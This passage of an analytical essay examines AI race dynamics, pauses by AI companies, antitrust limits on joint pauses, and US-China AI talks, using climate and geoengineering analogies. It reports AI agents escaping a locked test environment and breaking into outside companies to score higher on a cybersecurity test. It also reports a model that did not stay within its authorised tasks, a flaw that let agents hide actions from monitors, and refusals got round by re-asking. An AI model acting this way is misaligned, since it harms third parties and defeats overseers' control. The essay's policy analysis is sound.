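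Open release shortens this delay because followers no longer have to train a model themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the sharing of weights irreversible because websites that remove a model can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Users can also remove many of the safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but asking again a few times got around this. A long simulated attack on a company's network cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, although Claude got further. No one was defending the simulated networks, so these results don't show that the same attacks would succeed against a well-protected company.

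Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Closing Window* (August 2026) that this spread could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. He considers an agreement that would cap the computing power used to train any one model, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers and restrict research that makes the cap less effective. He lists developments that could make the agreement unworkable and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

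| Development | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| AI chips spread too widely to track | With difficulty |
| Developers learn to train one model across many small sites | With difficulty |
| Better algorithms reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs | Almost impossible |
| A developer trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| AI companies gain political influence | Yes |
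| States refuse international inspection | Yes |

The catch-up calculation also shows how quickly better algorithms would weaken a cap on computing power. Suppose governments limit training to 1 percent of the computing power that a dangerous model needs today. Developers could train such a model within the limit after 4.2 years if algorithms improve threefold each year, or after 1.1 years if they improve 60-fold. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research on algorithms.

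Controlling a dangerous model is much harder once someone has trained it. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run the trained model. The best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government could delete its copy but couldn't prove to its rivals that no other copies existed.

Barnett recommends that governments start tracking chips now, keep chip production in a few places and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. Renting would keep most chips in data centers that governments can monitor. But small states and companies would then depend on the owners of those data centers and on the governments that regulate them. Moonshot is a recent example of this dependence.

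His ratings are judgments, and he concedes that nobody knows how much spread would be too much. The case for acting early holds even without a date, provided that some of the losses are permanent and the precautions impose little burden. The first claim is convincing, at least for released models and published algorithms. The second is less certain, because permanent limits on who may buy chips or the machines that make them could heavily burden the countries left out.

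The leaders' restraint would still buy time, because followers would have to build a dangerous model themselves with much less computing power.

### What middle powers can do together

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but can shape how others use AI there through its market, regional influence or laws. Such states could pool their resources to build AI, or they could jointly pressure the leading states.

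Small states that pool their budgets can still fall far short of the leader. If ten states each had 1 percent of the leader's budget, together they would have 10 percent. With efficiency tripling each year, they would reach today's frontier in 2.1 years, compared with 4.2 years for one state alone. Matching the leader's budget would take a hundred such states. A joint project can therefore make sense for states that want a capable system under their own control, but it is a poor way to try to overtake the leader.

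Small actors could instead join a leader. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and AI companies. Allies would share the cost and contribute chips, energy, data and skilled people. According to the proposal, a project with many members would be safer, less prone to misuse and better able to signal peaceful intent. But China might see the partnership as a stronger rival, and in the model by Jensen and colleagues, modest help for one competitor can make a race more dangerous.

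Using laws to press the leaders has also drawn criticism. Anton Leicht, cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, argues that middle powers' rules never did much to constrain frontier development and are now counterproductive. In his view, the wish for AI sovereignty leaves these states on a "permanent periphery." His criticism is strongest where a developer can withdraw its product. A rule that applies only to AI sold in one country doesn't stop a company from training a more powerful model elsewhere.

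A few middle powers have much more direct influence because the leaders can't easily replace what they supply. Taiwan has its chip factories, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. These governments could slow both leading states by withholding supplies. But doing so would be expensive for them, and all three rely on the United States for military protection.

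Other middle powers would need a large coalition. Alex Amadori and colleagues proposed one in 2025 that would use trade restrictions to deter any state, including a superpower, from building superintelligence. As in Nordhaus's climate club, the penalty would have to exceed what the target expects to gain. A government that expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power would probably accept heavy trade losses. It could also threaten coalition members, as the United States did before the vote on shipping emissions.

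*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a council run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Other states could join the council if they had significant power or specific leverage over AI development. Middle powers would probably have the most influence if both leading states already preferred restraint but didn't trust each other. The middle powers could then supply trusted inspectors, host monitored data centers or refuse to shelter developers that tried to escape the rules, none of which requires them to overpower another state.

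### Small emitters and climate targets

Small emitters have little effect on the climate individually but a large effect together. Countries outside the six largest emitters produced 38 percent of greenhouse gas emissions in 2025. If 100 countries that each produce 0.2 percent of world emissions stopped emitting, the total would fall by 20 percent, more than the United States emits. Each of the 100 can correctly say that its own cuts hardly matter, but if all of them act on that reasoning, none of that reduction will happen.

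Small states have influenced the world's climate targets. The Alliance of Small Island States, founded in 1990, represents countries that together produce less than 1 percent of global emissions. It campaigned for years to limit warming to 1.5°C instead of 2°C, because some of its members could lose much of their land to rising seas. Larger countries accepted 1.5°C as an aim of the Paris Agreement. In 2018 the United Nations' climate science panel reported that meeting it would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050, and many governments then adopted that date.

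Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 300,000 people, led the campaign to bring climate change before the International Court of Justice. In July 2025 the court advised that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. The opinion isn't binding, but people can cite it in national courts.

These successes depended on international rules that give small states a say. The climate talks make decisions by consensus, and every state has a vote in the United Nations General Assembly. The successes also required little of the large emitters at first, since the Paris Agreement doesn't punish a country for missing its target. Small states changed what governments promised, but had much less power over whether governments kept those promises.

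### One country cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering would reflect some sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying fine particles high in the atmosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a deliberate program would cost about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years, an amount dozens of countries could afford.

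The economist Martin Weitzman called the resulting problem a "free driver." Unlike emission cuts, cooling is so cheap that the state wanting the most can provide it for everyone. Suppose three states would like the planet to be 0.5, 1 and 2 degrees cooler. The third sprays until the planet is 2 degrees cooler, and the others can't undo this by spraying less. If each state's harm is the square of the difference between the actual cooling and its ideal, the total harm is 3.25, compared with about 1.2 if they had settled on the average. Weitzman proposed in 2015 that countries decide the amount of cooling by a supermajority vote.

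Joshua Horton and others have replied that large states could stop a small one. Smith and Wagner's program would need about 4,000 flights in its first year and 60,000 in its fifteenth, too many to hide. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so the flights would have to continue. A stronger state could threaten sanctions, close airspace or destroy the aircraft. An American start-up released a few balloons of sulfur dioxide in Mexico in April 2022. The Mexican government announced a ban in January 2023, a few weeks after the press reported the launches.

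The reply is convincing for a small country acting against the wishes of the great powers. It doesn't rule out a free driver with nuclear weapons, or a small country that a great power protects. Stopping a program also becomes more dangerous the longer it has run, because the warming it had offset would return within a few years, so other states would need to object early.

Large states have no similar way to stop a dangerous AI model after its release, because thousands of people may have copies and can keep using them without a fleet of aircraft.

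## How AI developers and governments have acted under competition

Between early 2023 and November 2026, AI companies stopped part of their work for safety reasons several times, but no two publicly agreed to stop together. They mostly offered to slow down if their rivals did. The United States and China agreed to discuss the dangers and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither promised to slow its AI development. Much of this fits the models of a race. The exceptions are the times a company held back alone, which a company in a prisoner's dilemma would not do.

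### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that this was because no lab could be confident that the others would stop too.

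That explanation describes a stag hunt, but labs in a prisoner's dilemma would have behaved the same way. Nobody offered the labs a way to check on one another, so the episode doesn't show which game they were in. A pause would also have set some labs back more than others. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a few weeks later that it wasn't yet training a successor. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

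### Anthropic's changing promises

Later in 2023, Anthropic published a policy under which it would stop developing a model if the safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety frameworks within eight months. But in April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

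In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy avoids the risk that Anthropic would have to stop while others carried on, but it lets the company continue in a close race, when the temptation to rush is strongest. If three companies a few weeks apart all followed this rule, none of them would have to pause.

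In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors, and said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. As Felstead summarizes the terms, well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic argued that a unilateral pause would only change which company was ahead.

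No rival accepted Anthropic's offer. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that OpenAI had said in a policy paper two days earlier that elected governments, not any single company, should set the pace of development. Google and Meta released new products that week. Anthropic released two stronger models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after its appeal.

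Fudan University considers these releases out of line with the appeal. But in a stag hunt, a company that would gladly stop if the others did will still race as long as they do. A company with no intention of stopping could also have made the same offer to stop if the others did, because it wouldn't have to do anything until everyone else accepted.

### Pauses after the breaches

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests.

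Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused again in September after another escape. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that this pause lasted 11 days. Reuters reported the canceled release.

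| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) aimed at releasing its latest models | Two weeks, announced August 18 |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced August 31 |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 |
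| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorized tasks | Shelved in September |

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources to safety. Each company acted alone, after its own agents had caused trouble, and neither made resuming work conditional on what the other did. Rivals didn't stop during OpenAI's 11-day pause, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon.

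The August pauses seem to have done OpenAI little harm, since it began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after restarting its largest run. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt the company more, because it gave up a finished product while its rivals were selling new ones. GPT-6 Astra remained on sale, though, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the company lost.

The breaches may have made a short pause worthwhile for the company that took it. Suppose each week of pausing costs a company 1, and another breach would cost it 20 in lost customers and lawsuits. If two weeks of repairs cut the chance of another breach from 30 to 10 percent, they save the company 4 on average and cost it 2, so it pauses whatever its rivals do. If two more weeks would cut the chance only from 10 to 5 percent, they would save 1 and cost 2, so the company goes back to work.

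But a breach also hurts others. If the total harm were 100, rather than just the 20 that falls on the company, the extra two weeks would be worth 5 to the world. The company did pause, but it therefore resumes too early. A joint pause could last longer because no company would lose customers to the others. If that loss made up half the weekly cost of pausing, the extra two weeks would cost the company 1, and it would just break even.

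This reading explains why the pauses were short and ended once the companies made repairs. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses they found and then resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company would stop for a danger that threatens everyone but hasn't yet caused the company any trouble.

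OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but did not announce it until October 23. A rival that had paused in response would have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI restarted, twice as long as the pause itself. OpenAI had not promised to report sooner, but the delay shows how much a joint pause would depend on inspectors. Those inspectors would also need good access. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs.

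### Who supports a slowdown

In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier." They urged the American government to back an international system that could slow AI development, and wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had talked to the White House about the need to slow down.

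In a September 12 essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier," Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right." A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He said Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian broadcaster ETV Bharat.

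Altman's promise is the clearest case of one leading company following another's restraint, in this case a promise to admit evaluators. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy, but it doesn't give rivals a head start, as stopping development would. If the evaluators can report what they see, they also shorten the detection lag, which any later agreement would need. Supporting the rest of Amodei's plan required less sacrifice. Musk gave up nothing by praising an essay, and no company had to slow down unless the others, and eventually China, did the same.

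Some critics suspect that leading developers want a slowdown to protect themselves. David Sacks, the White House adviser, argued that Anthropic wanted government intervention to protect its position and suppress cheaper open models. Holger Mueller, a technology analyst, asked whether it wanted to halt its competitors or gain time for its own work. According to Fudan University, Anthropic filed confidentially to go public shortly after investors valued it at $965 billion, and three days before its June appeal. A warning about the power of its models could also advertise them.

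Whether a rule protects incumbents depends on what it requires. Safety tests costing $50 million would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 10 percent of the revenue of one that earns $500 million. A strict pause at the frontier helps followers, because they can catch up while the leader is stopped. A leader that cared only about its lead would therefore favor expensive tests and oppose a long pause, unless the pause also stopped its followers.

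The companies' positions partly fit the critics' suspicion. OpenAI and Anthropic, which lead the market, spoke in favor of pacing, and Zuckerberg, whose company trails them, did not. But Musk's company was also behind, and employees of Google and Meta signed the letter. The share sale is also ambiguous. Investors would be unlikely to welcome a halt in developing Anthropic's main product, so its appeal for a pause helps its valuation only if they don't expect one. In any case, a company can profit from a rule that also benefits everyone else, as DuPont did when it backed limits on CFCs and sold the substitutes.

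Other critics doubt the danger. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called Anthropic's June report a "bait and switch" because its evidence was mostly about programming tools that people supervise, which he considers very different from AI that improves itself. If companies privately agree with him, their race is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than a stag hunt, and assurance that their rivals would stop wouldn't be enough to make them stop too.

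### Whether competitors may agree to stop

Companies that agreed to pause together could also face lawsuits in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms (the "rule of reason"), but they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, whatever the justification. These usually include agreements among competitors to limit output. Felstead, who works on competition law and AI, argues that they might also include a joint pause, because the companies would be agreeing when not to bring products to market.

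Felstead assesses the legal risk using a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this proposal, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it and notify other developers, which would then pause work on similar models. They would all resume once they met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on who promises what to whom.

| How the labs would pause | Legal risk | Reason |
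|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself under public pressure | Low | The labs have made no agreement |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Moderate | One lab's failed test still limits another lab's output |
| The labs sign an agreement with one another | High | They openly promise to limit output |

A pause that each lab decides on for itself is the safest design legally but the least useful, because a lab can restart whenever it likes. Commitments, notices, inspections and penalties would help a pause last, but a plaintiff could use each to prove that the companies had an agreement.

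Safety may not be a good enough defense against an antitrust claim. An association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't party to any sale. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the plaintiff's loss, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government doesn't.

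Antitrust law probably explains little of what has happened so far. It didn't stop any lab from pausing alone in 2023, and the companies that rejected Anthropic's offer gave other reasons. It would matter more if several companies wanted to stop. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and new guidelines could reduce the uncertainty. Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution, because companies that stop when a statute requires it aren't conspiring. He doesn't expect one soon, and he opposes a general antitrust exemption for an industry with so few large companies.

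### From the Paris statement to the White House accord

The American government has mostly pushed in the opposite direction. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The statement was not binding, so signing it would have placed no real burden on them. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on governance and neglected national security. Vice President JD Vance used the summit to criticize "hand-wringing about safety."

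Other governments moved in the same direction. Kraus (2025) notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute after the summit, and that the G7's statement on AI that June did not include the word "safety". He attributes much of this to Donald Trump's influence. But France had changed course before Trump's election. In late 2023, 18 months after proposing to regulate general-purpose AI models, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing strict European rules for them. The French AI company Mistral had been founded in between, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, warned that the law could kill the company. Governments therefore retreated from safety partly because of American pressure and partly to protect their own industries, which have influenced AI policy much as coal companies have influenced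 climate policy.

By September 2026 many of the American AI companies were asking for a slowdown, and Trump refused. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported him saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes." A government that slows only its own companies risks falling behind China, just as a company that pauses alone risks falling behind its rivals, so the request left Trump with the same problem the companies had faced. The companies had also asked for an international system, which would restrain China too, and his refusal did not address that request.

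On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after his preferred term for AI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, the government can't enforce it in court, and it doesn't limit how fast the companies may develop AI, so in Gan's model it would not slow them.

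The auditors could still be useful if they told the government or the other companies what they found. An agreement on speed would be hard to monitor without them, because governments have few experts and computers of their own. Chatham House, a London international affairs institute, notes that Britain gave its AI institute £100 million over two years and argues that the major private labs spend more than that in a week. Regulators therefore mostly depend on what companies choose to show them.

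### The talks between the United States and China

Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it would hold formal talks with Washington on governing AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments set up what the White House called the Super Intelligence Dialogue and agreed on a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House didn't define what counts as an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

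Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for using the channel was an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, as OpenAI's agents had done in the United States. Kyle Chan, who also spoke to VOA, gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

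The channel could prevent a dangerous mistake, since a government under attack from a runaway AI system might think its rival had ordered the attack. It doesn't limit what either country may build, though it could help indirectly if frequent reports convinced both governments that the danger was high. But a government that reports an accident also reveals what its systems can do and how badly it controls them, so it will be tempted to report little.

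The next exchange was due by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, but Reuters' and NPR's reports on the meeting mentioned no separate session of the dialogue. Trump said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" without discussing what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he promised "joint guardrails," but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

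The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi more generally as wanting AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new understanding will work.

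Few leaders want to hand command of their armed forces to a machine, so each government has its own reasons to keep the promise not to do so, whatever the other does. The promise resembles shallow treaties, in which states agree to do what they would have done anyway. The temptation to break it would grow if an automated force could react much faster than one that waits for human orders, and neither government could easily tell from outside which kind of force its rival had.

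Both governments continued to compete on speed. Washington had tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting, and Bessent said the agreement on weapons would not affect the contest for AI supremacy. Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In the same article, the Chinese trade expert Cui Fan concluded that the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. China has little reason to accept a freeze on those terms. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, and that the September results may be nearly as much as the relationship allows.

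Trump's party lost control of both chambers of Congress on November 3, and an analyst quoted by CNA thought this left him less room to keep his promises to Xi. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

### Whether rules need a crisis

Chatham House doubts that governments will agree on serious limits on AI in ordinary times. It thinks durable rules may come only after a crisis makes doing nothing politically harder than cooperating. It argues that the United States has no reason to accept international limits on companies it could regulate on its own, and that China can't accept inspectors who would see its confidential models and training methods.

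The argument about China is stronger, because inspections that prove compliance can also reveal secrets. The argument about the United States leaves out the main benefit of an agreement, which is the other side's restraint. The United States can slow its own companies by law, but it would need an agreement to get China to do the same. An American government that feared Chinese AI enough would therefore have a reason to negotiate even if it could regulate everything at home.

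The breaches of 2026 were a small test of the Chatham House view. Within three months of the attack on Hugging Face, companies had paused some of their work and accepted outside evaluators, and the two leading states had agreed on a channel for incidents. None of them accepted a limit on the speed of development. The breaches may have done too little damage, but the theory is hard to refute if any failure can be explained by saying the crisis was too small. A larger disaster might lead the two governments to blame each other, or nobody might be able to recover from it. Kraus argues for preparing earlier, because governments that wait may have to act in a hurry without the institutions or trust they need.

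Some people compare the incident channel to the Cold War hotline (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war, and banned most nuclear tests the same summer. They did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing into the 1980s.
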